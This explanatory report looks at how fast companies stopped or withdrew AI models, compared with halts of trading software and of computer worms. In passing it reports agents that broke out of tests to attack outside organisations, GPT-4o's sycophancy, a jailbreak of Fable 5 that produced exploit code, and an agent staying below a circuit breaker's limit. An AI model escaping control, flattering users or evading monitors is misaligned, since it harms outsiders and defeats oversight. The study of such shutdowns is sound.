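This is defensible for Sol because its agents attacked Hugging Face with the hacking filters switched off, and OpenAI says its retrospective tests indicate that the safeguards on its products would have prevented the attack. It is less defensible for Mythos 5, because those partners use it with fewer restrictions. Anthropic was still developing rules for them a month after it disclosed the break-ins.

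These stops fell short of what Shlegeris would ask of a company that catches a model scheming, which includes getting independent experts to agree before it resumes. Neither company has said it caught one, so the standard may be too demanding here. OpenAI's September pause came closest to this standard. It covered the company's most capable models and was announced within days, but OpenAI itself decided when to resume.

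Outsiders depend on the companies for almost all of the dates. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, makes this criticism of Anthropic's November delay, since nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see pretraining begin. The post accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. OpenAI's pauses have no comparable check.

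### Costs, rivals and public attention

Stopping was expensive but probably affordable. OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that computing for the company's investigation into the Hugging Face attack cost $4 million to $15 million. The greatest harm may be to a company's competitive position. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the September pause had hurt it competitively. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after that pause began.

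Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, so it had a strong reason to avoid bad news that autumn. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Its shares still rose by about 7 percent on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, which suggests that investors didn't see six weeks as a serious loss. The rise doesn't show that they like pauses, because they could already have read about the delay in the prospectus, and index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

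Pausing training also costs little in the short run, because the resulting model would not have earned money for months. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn. Holding back a finished model is harder. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release between February and June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is impressive for the same reason.

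The companies were also under pressure to stop. They had to deal with the organisations their agents had broken into, and by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. It had also told the White House that it was delaying Astra. At Anthropic, many employees and some senior leaders signed a letter asking for greater coordination on the pace of development. Both companies also had a selfish reason to stop, since an agent that can break out of a test can damage its developer's own systems, as OpenAI's did in July. It is unclear from these accounts which pressure was decisive, but most of the pressures became much stronger after the summer's incidents.

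### Stopping alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing powerful models, once required the company to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

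The argument for this change is that a developer that pauses alone bears all the losses while its rivals keep building similar models. If a less careful rival then takes the lead, the pause may make the world less safe. A proposal summarised by Fudan University follows this reasoning and would have leading laboratories in several countries pause together, with a way to verify that they had done so.

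The argument is strong when the aim is to slow the whole field, but much weaker when the aim is to stop a company's own agents from attacking people. An insecure sandbox endangers outsiders whatever competitors do, and the company running it can remove that danger alone. OpenAI did so in August and September without waiting for anyone, and Anthropic paused in July, five months after dropping its pledge. The policy change therefore suggests that Anthropic feared a long pause that its rivals didn't share, but it didn't reliably predict how the company would handle a problem it could fix in weeks.

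But a dangerous model might not be fixable in weeks, and then the competition problem would return in full. On September 12, Amodei called for slower improvement across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Endorsing a slower pace requires no sacrifice, and executives benefit from the idea that nobody should have to stop alone. But OpenAI repeated the point in November, after a pause that it said had set it back, and asked for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones.

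Critics think the companies are still asking for too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that AI research should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely.

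Amodei's November proposals give a rough idea of how much competition shortens a voluntary pause. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the field before using it to help build more capable ones. It wants Congress to make every leading developer, including itself, wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. Anthropic calls its rule an experiment, so caution about an untested procedure may explain part of the difference.

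## Withdrawing a model from the public: GPT-4o, Grok and Claude Fable 5

Customers notice at once when a company withdraws a model they use, whereas they barely notice a pause in training. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each withdrawn a public model or part of one within hours or days of deciding to. None of the models resisted or hid anything from its developer. GPT-4o and Grok wrote harmful text openly, and Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 because of a government order, not for misbehaviour. These cases therefore show only how fast institutions act, and a system that resisted could take longer to stop.

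### The flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the response. The company finished the release on Friday, April 25, and watched usage and user feedback over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation), and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began moving users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

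OpenAI doesn't say when the first complaints arrived. If we count Sunday as the day it detected the problem, detection took about three days, the decision less than a day and the halt about one more. The halt was slow partly because OpenAI chose to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. That is reasonable when the known harm is bad advice, but a company facing a worse harm might have to accept an outage.

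ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so people had a great many conversations with the model in even a few days. The rollback could not undo what they had already done on the model's advice.

OpenAI had a chance to avoid this before the launch, when some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their doubts mostly concerned tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI went ahead with the launch and later called this the wrong decision.

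The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because people often enjoy flattery and so tend to favor a flattering model when a company asks which version they prefer. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it thinks this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users' liking for flattery may therefore have made the model more sycophantic and then helped it pass the trial.

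In 2025, OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Testers who disliked the model's personality had no comparable power. The company has since promised to treat a model's bad behaviour as a reason to block its launch, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the measurements look good. In June 2026, its on-call staff still let the ExploitGym run continue when they again had a real warning and a plausible reason to carry on.

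### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI faced opposition from users when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many found the new model cold, according to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025). Some cancelled their subscriptions, as the title of *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) indicates. On August 8, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12, all paying users could choose it again, according to posts by Altman that Willison collected.

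Altman seemed surprised. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

OpenAI could reverse the withdrawal quickly because it had never turned GPT-4o off. Software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send requests to a model.

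The final retirement from ChatGPT came on February 13, 2026. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and OpenAI (2026) announced the date 15 days ahead. Only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's very large user base still chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some of them were distressed, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users trying to make replacements. OpenAI still retired the model from ChatGPT but kept it available in the API.

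This history supports part of the claim that a system can become too valued to switch off. Protests by some customers made OpenAI reverse its withdrawal of GPT-4o within about a day, and the model stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. Oliver Sourbut's prediction that emotional attachment would make people resist shutdowns also looks right.

But in August OpenAI was replacing an old product, not responding to an emergency, so it lost little by giving in to users. In April it had withdrawn an update to the same model because it thought the update was harmful. The two cases aren't fully comparable, since users had only a few days to grow fond of that update. Neither episode shows what OpenAI would do if it found a serious danger in a model that people had loved for a year.

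The delay also made the retirement easier. Users had told OpenAI that they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and they got six months, which a company can't offer in an emergency.

### Grok's faulty instructions

Grok is a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also runs a Grok account on the social network X that replies to people who tag it. In May 2025 the account began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. The next day, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the account's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. xAI did not say when it reversed the change. It promised to publish its system prompts and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

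On July 8, Grok's account praised Hitler. In a July 12 statement, xAI blamed a software update that had put outdated instructions into use for 16 hours. These included instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok answered and not to worry about offending people, which xAI said led the account to echo extremist users. The company said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and immediately began investigating. It then switched off the account's text replies and removed the outdated code.

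According to xAI, the model itself was not the cause, so there was no need to withdraw it. Switching off one account was a small step that left Grok available elsewhere. Even so, the faulty instructions stayed live for most of a day, less than two months after xAI had promised constant monitoring. Staff had already noticed the problem for part of that time, and they could have silenced the account before looking for the cause.

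### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with safeguards that block dangerous hacking requests. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

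Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. He spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. At least five other companies had contacted officials by the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

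Accounts conflict about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government's ultimatum came without warning. Anthropic's side says the government called with the ultimatum at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without providing details of the threat.

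Anthropic did not comply by the deadline. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter imposing export controls, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from using either model without a licence. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei realised that the order would force the models offline and phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

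Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived and about nine hours after the ultimatum. The shutdown came little more than a day after Jassy's call. Disabling the models probably took only a small part of that evening, since Anthropic was also trying to change officials' minds.

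A US official told Axios that Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction. His letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, according to Reuters (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said no interagency review preceded the letter because the rules did not require one.

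Skipping that review saved time but removed a chance to catch a mistake, and the government may well have made one. Anthropic found that each of eight other models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. These were the company's own tests, but the security expert Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. If they are right, the government responded extremely fast to something close to a false alarm. But officials could not be sure on June 12 that the same technique wouldn't unlock something worse. A person familiar with their thinking told Axios that officials would never have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and fixed the problem or paused access.

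Restoring the models took about 18 days. Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by that Sunday, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. The US official said the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged the company's first changes inadequate. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time.

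Restoring access took nearly a hundred times as long as removing it. Companies therefore have a reason to resist even a stop that is meant to be brief, because it may last longer. The slow return may also discourage firms from reporting problems in a partner's model, and Amazon employees were already joking that their company had "snitched".

Users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for those 18 days, but Anthropic's other models kept working. Willison got an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8 instead. Customers who had upgraded after the launch could get a partial refund if they cancelled before June 20, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch*. When Fable 5 returned, the new filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

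The suspension is some evidence against the premise that dependence makes AI too hard to switch off. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, yet the government had it switched off in an evening. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers could have come to rely on it, and those who had could fall back on Opus 4.8. By contrast, GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for more than a year before its users protested.

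### One operator, and an earlier version ready to run

Companies can withdraw models like these quickly because the models run on servers the companies control or rent, and customers never receive a copy. Software on those servers passes each request to a particular set of weights. To withdraw a model, engineers change that software to send requests to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or to return an error, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions the order's legal basis on the ground that users see Fable 5's answers but not its weights.

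Having an earlier version ready makes it easier both to decide to withdraw a model and to carry out the withdrawal, because customers still have a model to use. But the company must have kept the old version in working order, with enough processors to serve everyone, and the old version must not have the same fault, as last month's model would if the problem began two months ago.

A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download gives up this control. Anyone with the weights and the model's architecture (the design of its network) has the whole working model and can run it on a private machine without contacting the developer, so the developer has no request to refuse or redirect. The developer can take down its own download page, and cloud companies may agree to stop offering the model, but neither step affects private copies. A corrected version helps only people who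 choose to install it. If 10,000 people had downloaded a dangerous model and 99 percent of them agreed to delete it, 100 would still have copies, and any of them could put the model back online.

The same permanence protects users from withdrawals they don't want. Devoted users of GPT-4o would not have needed to build imitations if they had owned copies of the weights. Hugging Face also benefited from open weights when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack.

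Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute argued for caution after the sycophantic update, pointing out that OpenAI could not have rolled back an open model. Once an outsider has downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer prevent it from spreading. OpenAI overruled its testers in April 2025 and corrected the mistake within a week. If the weights had been open, it could only have published a better model and hoped that people would switch.

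## Automated trading: Knight Capital and the 2010 flash crash

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, after its trading software ran out of control for about 45 minutes. Restoring an earlier version made things worse, although this is usually a safe way to stop faulty software and worked when OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, an automatic five-second pause was enough to halt a collapse in one American market. The programs in both cases were far simpler than today's AI agents, but they did more damage every second, and investigators later reconstructed both events in unusual detail.

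### How Knight's old code came back

The fullest account of Knight's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock trading. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, took a customer's order, split it into smaller orders and sent these to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight added code to SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on August 1. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight also reused the marker that had once activated Power Peg, so that it would now activate the new code. This was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server. A technician updated only seven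 of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counting to another part of the software in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg. When Power Peg ran again on the eighth server, it kept sending orders without limit.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own.

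### Where the 45 minutes went

Knight had a warning before it lost any money. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who understood the first email would have had 89 minutes to act before the market opened, almost twice as long as the unwanted trading lasted. But the message named a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, and the word "disabled" made it sound harmless.

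Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened, so they probably detected the problem within a few minutes. They could not quickly tell where the position came from, because the account collected unmatched trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, and it didn't display account limits.

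Decision time and halt time together took up most of the 45 minutes. The SEC doesn't say when anyone ordered a stop, so the two can't be separated. Most of the delay was probably decision time, because Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system and its technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. The team could have cut all of Knight's connections to the exchanges without knowing the cause, but that would have interrupted the firm's whole business.

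During the search, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Suspecting the new code was reasonable, because it had gone into full use that morning. But incoming orders still carried the reused marker, so those servers began running Power Peg too. The SEC doesn't give the time of this attempt, so it's impossible to say how much it added to the loss.

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. At that rate, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The loss didn't actually grow evenly, because the faulty trading spread to more servers partway through and the final figure depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares. The SEC doesn't say how long this clean-up took. The losses left Knight short of capital, and its parent company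 merged with another trading firm, GETCO, the following July.

### Why the rule on risk controls did not help

Knight was already subject to the SEC's market access rule, which was meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. It requires automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would take the firm past a preset financial limit or looks like a mistake or a duplicate.

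Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The final position was more than 3,300 times the limit. If the position grew at a steady pace, it passed $2 million within the first second. Such a low limit might have stopped ordinary trading too often, but at that pace even a $100 million limit would have stopped SMARS after about 40 seconds, at an average cost of about $7 million.

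Knight's compliance staff missed this gap because they listed the controls the firm already had and confirmed that those worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS failed. Several controls checked orders on their way into SMARS, but none adequately compared the orders coming out with those going in. Staff also disagreed about whether some of the firm's procedures required them to evaluate a control or only confirm that it existed. Knight's chief executive then signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply, which was not what the rule required, though the SEC accepted that the wording was an honest mistake.

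Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. OpenAI's repair of its package server in July 2026 was similarly narrow.

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3 percent of what the accident had already cost Knight, so it would do little to deter a firm that was not already deterred by the risk of such an accident. The rule relied heavily on firms to assess their own controls honestly and well, and Knight seems to have assessed its controls honestly but badly.

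### The five-second pause

The flash crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its central findings at length in *The Flash Crash*.

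At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a group of mutual funds started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when the market was busier. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts at first, then started selling them to one another. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie notes in *The Five-Second Pause* that these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but together ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The trading looked like demand, but hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts. By 2:45:28, buy orders covered less than 1 percent as many contracts as they had at the start of the day.

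Stop orders then drove the price down further. A stop order automatically sells once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next stop order. According to exchange records described in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), one stop order for 150 contracts started a chain that took the price from 1,062 to 1,056 in about 5 milliseconds. A person needs about 140 milliseconds to react even to a sudden noise, according to MacKenzie, so nobody could have intervened.

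The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, had a circuit breaker called Stop Logic that automatically paused trades for five seconds if stop orders were about to move the price by more than six points. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, as long as new orders named a price. An auction then set a single price at which trading resumed. The E-mini reopened slightly higher, at 1,056.75, and rose by about 40 points in the next three minutes.

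Such a short pause was enough because the market lacked buyers only briefly. No news justified the sudden fall, and plenty of people and programs were willing to buy at the lower price once they had time to place orders. These buyers didn't need to know why the price had dropped, whereas Knight's staff thought they had to find the cause before they could stop the trading. The pause also interrupted the chain of stop orders. The original cause remained, since the funds' program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when trading resumed.

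One event can't prove that the price would have kept falling without the pause. Donohue, the chief executive of CME's parent company, had an interest in crediting its technology. But slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) prepared that month also show the rebound starting at the pause, and such an immediate recovery is hard to attribute to chance. The regulators' advisory committee agreed that the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. After such news, buyers would have a good reason to stay away.

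### Stocks without a common pause

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini recovered. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a falling share, but Donohue thinks orders went to other exchanges, some of which had very few buyers. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, had been trading at about $40 but sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the pause in the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

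Kill switches inside trading firms made the 2010 flash crash worse. Some firms' systems shut down automatically when prices moved unusually far, and at others, staff pressed what MacKenzie describes as a large red stop button on their screens. Stopping was sensible for each firm, because it could not tell whether its data were faulty or a catastrophe had occurred. But so many firms withdrew at once that sellers could find almost no buyers. The pause in the E-mini had avoided this problem by stopping buyers and sellers together.

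A circuit breaker for the whole stock market had existed since the late 1980s, but it did not trigger that day. The Dow Jones index fell by just under 10 percent, and at that hour only a 20 percent fall would have halted trading. CME could set the E-mini's limit at about half a percent because an unnecessary five-second pause does very little harm. A long halt across the whole market does much more harm, so regulators and exchanges had chosen a limit that few emergencies would reach.

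### What each kind of control removes

Five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a trial rule that would pause trading in a large company's shares on every exchange if their price moved 10 percent within five minutes. This closed the gap that had let orders move between exchanges. The market-wide limits also became stricter later. During the Covid panic in March 2020, a 7 percent fall halted trading for 15 minutes, and Markets Media's *Stock Swoon Tests Market Structure* reports that prices steadied afterwards. A 20 percent fall now ends trading for the day, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

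The table compares the main controls.

| Control | How it works | Time it removes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade risk control | Rejects an order that breaks a limit on size, credit or capital | Detection, decision and halt time for that order | Harmful orders within the limits |
| Price band | Rejects an order priced too far from the current market | Detection, decision and halt time for that order | Harmful orders at ordinary prices |
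| Trading halt | Stops all trading in a product or market after a large price move | Detection, decision and halt time once the price reaches the limit | Damage before the limit; trading elsewhere |
| Firm's kill switch | Cuts off a firm's orders when a person gives the command | Most of the halt time | Everything that happens before someone decides to use it |

Price bands and trading halts would probably have done little for Knight, because its main problem was the number of orders, not their prices. The SEC found that only 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight dominated trading in them. A kill switch would have helped only if someone had been willing to use it early. Knight most needed a pre-trade control after SMARS, at the last point before orders left the firm.

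CME also had a control for malfunctioning programs. If a trading connection sent too many messages over three seconds, the exchange rejected further messages until the rate fell. This works even if nobody knows what is wrong with the program. A similar control at the stock exchanges could have limited a fault like Knight's, though the limit would have been hard to choose because high-speed traders normally send so many messages.

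### How far the comparison goes

Markets are unusually well suited to circuit breakers. An exchange can measure a price to the millisecond, and a sudden fall in the price is the harm it wants to stop. An AI agent's actions can be harder to interpret. An agent that reads a file of passwords may be doing its job, and when OpenAI's staff investigated a port sweep on June 27, 2026, they let the test continue. Some signals are much clearer, such as an outside connection from a machine that is supposed to be offline. Proposals for automatic shutdown of AI systems are most convincing when they rely on signals like that.

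The E-mini also trades on only one platform, so the exchange could stop every trade by refusing to carry it out. A developer has similar power over agents on its own servers, but not over copies running elsewhere. Exchanges can also undo some of the harm by cancelling trades, as they did with many of the most absurd ones of May 6, but nobody can undo the theft of a file.

Neither Knight's software nor the funds' selling program tried to get around a halt. Orders for falling shares reached other exchanges only because routing software normally looks for another place to trade. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, searched for ways out. An agent that knew a circuit breaker's limit could also stay just below it, for example by copying a database slowly over several weeks.

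## Computer worms that spread faster than people could respond

An exchange can halt every trade on its own platform, but nobody has comparable control over the internet. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help, so it quickly reaches networks that belong to thousands of separate owners. In July 2001, a worm called Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected at least 75,000, most of them within ten minutes. Neither worm could plan or change its methods, so these cases show the effect of speed alone.

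### The arithmetic of spread

A worm that finds new victims at a steady rate doubles at regular intervals. If it starts on N0 machines and doubles every d minutes, the number of infected machines after t minutes is:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

This can't go on for long, because more and more of the worm's attempts reach machines that it has already infected. The logistic formula allows for this. If K machines are vulnerable in total, then:

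N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N0 − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

The two formulas give almost the same answer early in an outbreak. The logistic curve is steepest when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines, then flattens towards K.

Code Red's doubling time was probably shorter than the 37 minutes given in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). A curve in *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, implies about 26 minutes, which also fits better with the worm's peak of more than 2,000 new infections a minute. A doubling time of 37 minutes would give a peak below 1,700. For Slammer, the internet research group CAIDA (2003) estimated a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take a second.

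The table uses the logistic formula to estimate how many infected machines defenders would have faced, assuming that each worm started on one machine.

| Response after | Code Red (d = 37 minutes) | Code Red (d = 26 minutes) | Slammer (d = 8.5 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1 | 1 | 133 |
| One hour | 3 | 5 | All 75,000 |
| One day | All 359,000 | All 359,000 | All 75,000 |

Defenders who respond one doubling time sooner have half as many infected machines to deal with. The doubling time was about half an hour for Code Red, and better organisation could speed up a response by that much. It was 8.5 seconds for Slammer, which is hardly enough time to read an alert.

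The real outbreaks didn't follow the formula exactly. Code Red's fast version appeared at about 10:00 UTC on July 19, and new infections seem to have peaked six or seven hours later, when it would have infected about half of its targets. The formula puts that point after 8 hours or more than 11, depending on the doubling time. The worm may have been faster because it started on several machines or reached vulnerable ones early by luck. Slammer should have infected 90 percent of its targets in under three minutes according to the formula, but it took up to ten because its copies filled the network connections and slowed one another. Its infections doubled every 8.5 seconds only during the first minute, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC).

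### How people responded

Slammer began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday. Within an hour, many sites were blocking its traffic, a quick response by ordinary standards. Conditions for blocking it were close to ideal, because the traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that carried little else of importance. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm did. Even the earliest filters came long after Slammer had infected almost every vulnerable machine, so they relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread.

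Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre's terminals in Bellevue, Washington. The disruption also made the worm obvious. If Slammer had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, Moore and his co-authors think it would probably have taken hours or days to identify the attack, and many infected machines might never have been found.

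People had much more time to respond to Code Red, but they used little of it. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on June 26, 2001, and the fast version of the worm appeared 23 days later. The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC on July 19, as programmed. Experts predicted that it would start again on August 1, and their warning received national news coverage. Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the infected addresses at random each day and found that only about 32 percent of the machines had the patch before the worm returned. The share rose to 64 percent only after the worm was spreading again, and by the end of August 1 the worm had reached about 275,000 addresses.

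Many owners probably left the flaw unfixed because they didn't know they had it, rather than because of institutional inertia. The flaw was in software for running websites, yet the number of infected machines rose each morning and fell each evening. The researchers suspected that many were office computers whose users had no idea they were running a web server, and so would not have realised that warnings applied to them.

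### The quarantine study

After the Code Red worm, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations in *Internet Quarantine* to work out how fast a defence would have to be. Their simulated worm tried ten random internet addresses a second, and 360,000 machines were vulnerable to it. They ran each simulation at least 100 times and measured how many machines were infected after 24 hours. They judged each defence by the number of infections that only 5 percent of runs exceeded, because a defence designed for the average outbreak would often fail. They counted "reaction time" from an infection until the defence was working, including detection, spreading the news and switching on the block.

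The researchers compared two ways to contain a worm. Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, while content filtering blocks any traffic that contains a pattern identified in the worm's code. The researchers first assumed that the whole internet took part. To keep the worm to 1 percent of the vulnerable machines, blacklisting then had to work within 20 minutes, while content filtering could take up to two hours.

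The 20-minute limit is the average time a copy of the worm needs to find its first victim. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and 360,000 of them belong to vulnerable machines, so a copy that tries ten addresses a second needs 4.3 billion / (10 × 360,000), or roughly 1,200 seconds. If defenders block each infected machine sooner than this, it infects fewer than one other machine on average and the outbreak dies out, but if they take longer, the outbreak keeps growing even if they keep adding machines to the list. For Slammer, the same calculation gives a limit of about ten seconds.

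Content filtering gives defenders more time because they need to create only one filter. The worm spreads freely until the filter is ready, but the filter then blocks every copy at once.

These limits are probably a little strict for Code Red. If each infected machine takes 20 minutes to find another victim, the worm doubles about every 14 minutes at first, which is faster than either estimate for the real one. But later worms could easily be faster. When the simulated worm tried 100 addresses a second, blacklisting had to work within 3 minutes to hold it to 10 percent of the machines, and filtering within 18 minutes. (The paper also gives 18 minutes for a limit of 1 percent, so the filtering figure is rough.) At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering had to work within 2 minutes. A person who has to be woken up can't respond that quickly, and the paper concluded that the defence would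 have to be automatic.

### Why participation mattered as much as speed

The researchers then stopped assuming that everyone took part. They gave the defenders two hours to react, which had been enough to contain the original worm when everyone filtered. When 75 percent of customer networks (those of businesses, universities and other users) filtered their own traffic, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day.

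The largest internet providers achieved far more, because they also carry traffic between other networks. The ten largest could block almost 90 percent of the routes between vulnerable machines. With the 20 largest taking part, the worm reached only a minority of the machines, and with the 40 largest it reached less than 5 percent. A hundred large providers did much better than over 5,000 customer networks.

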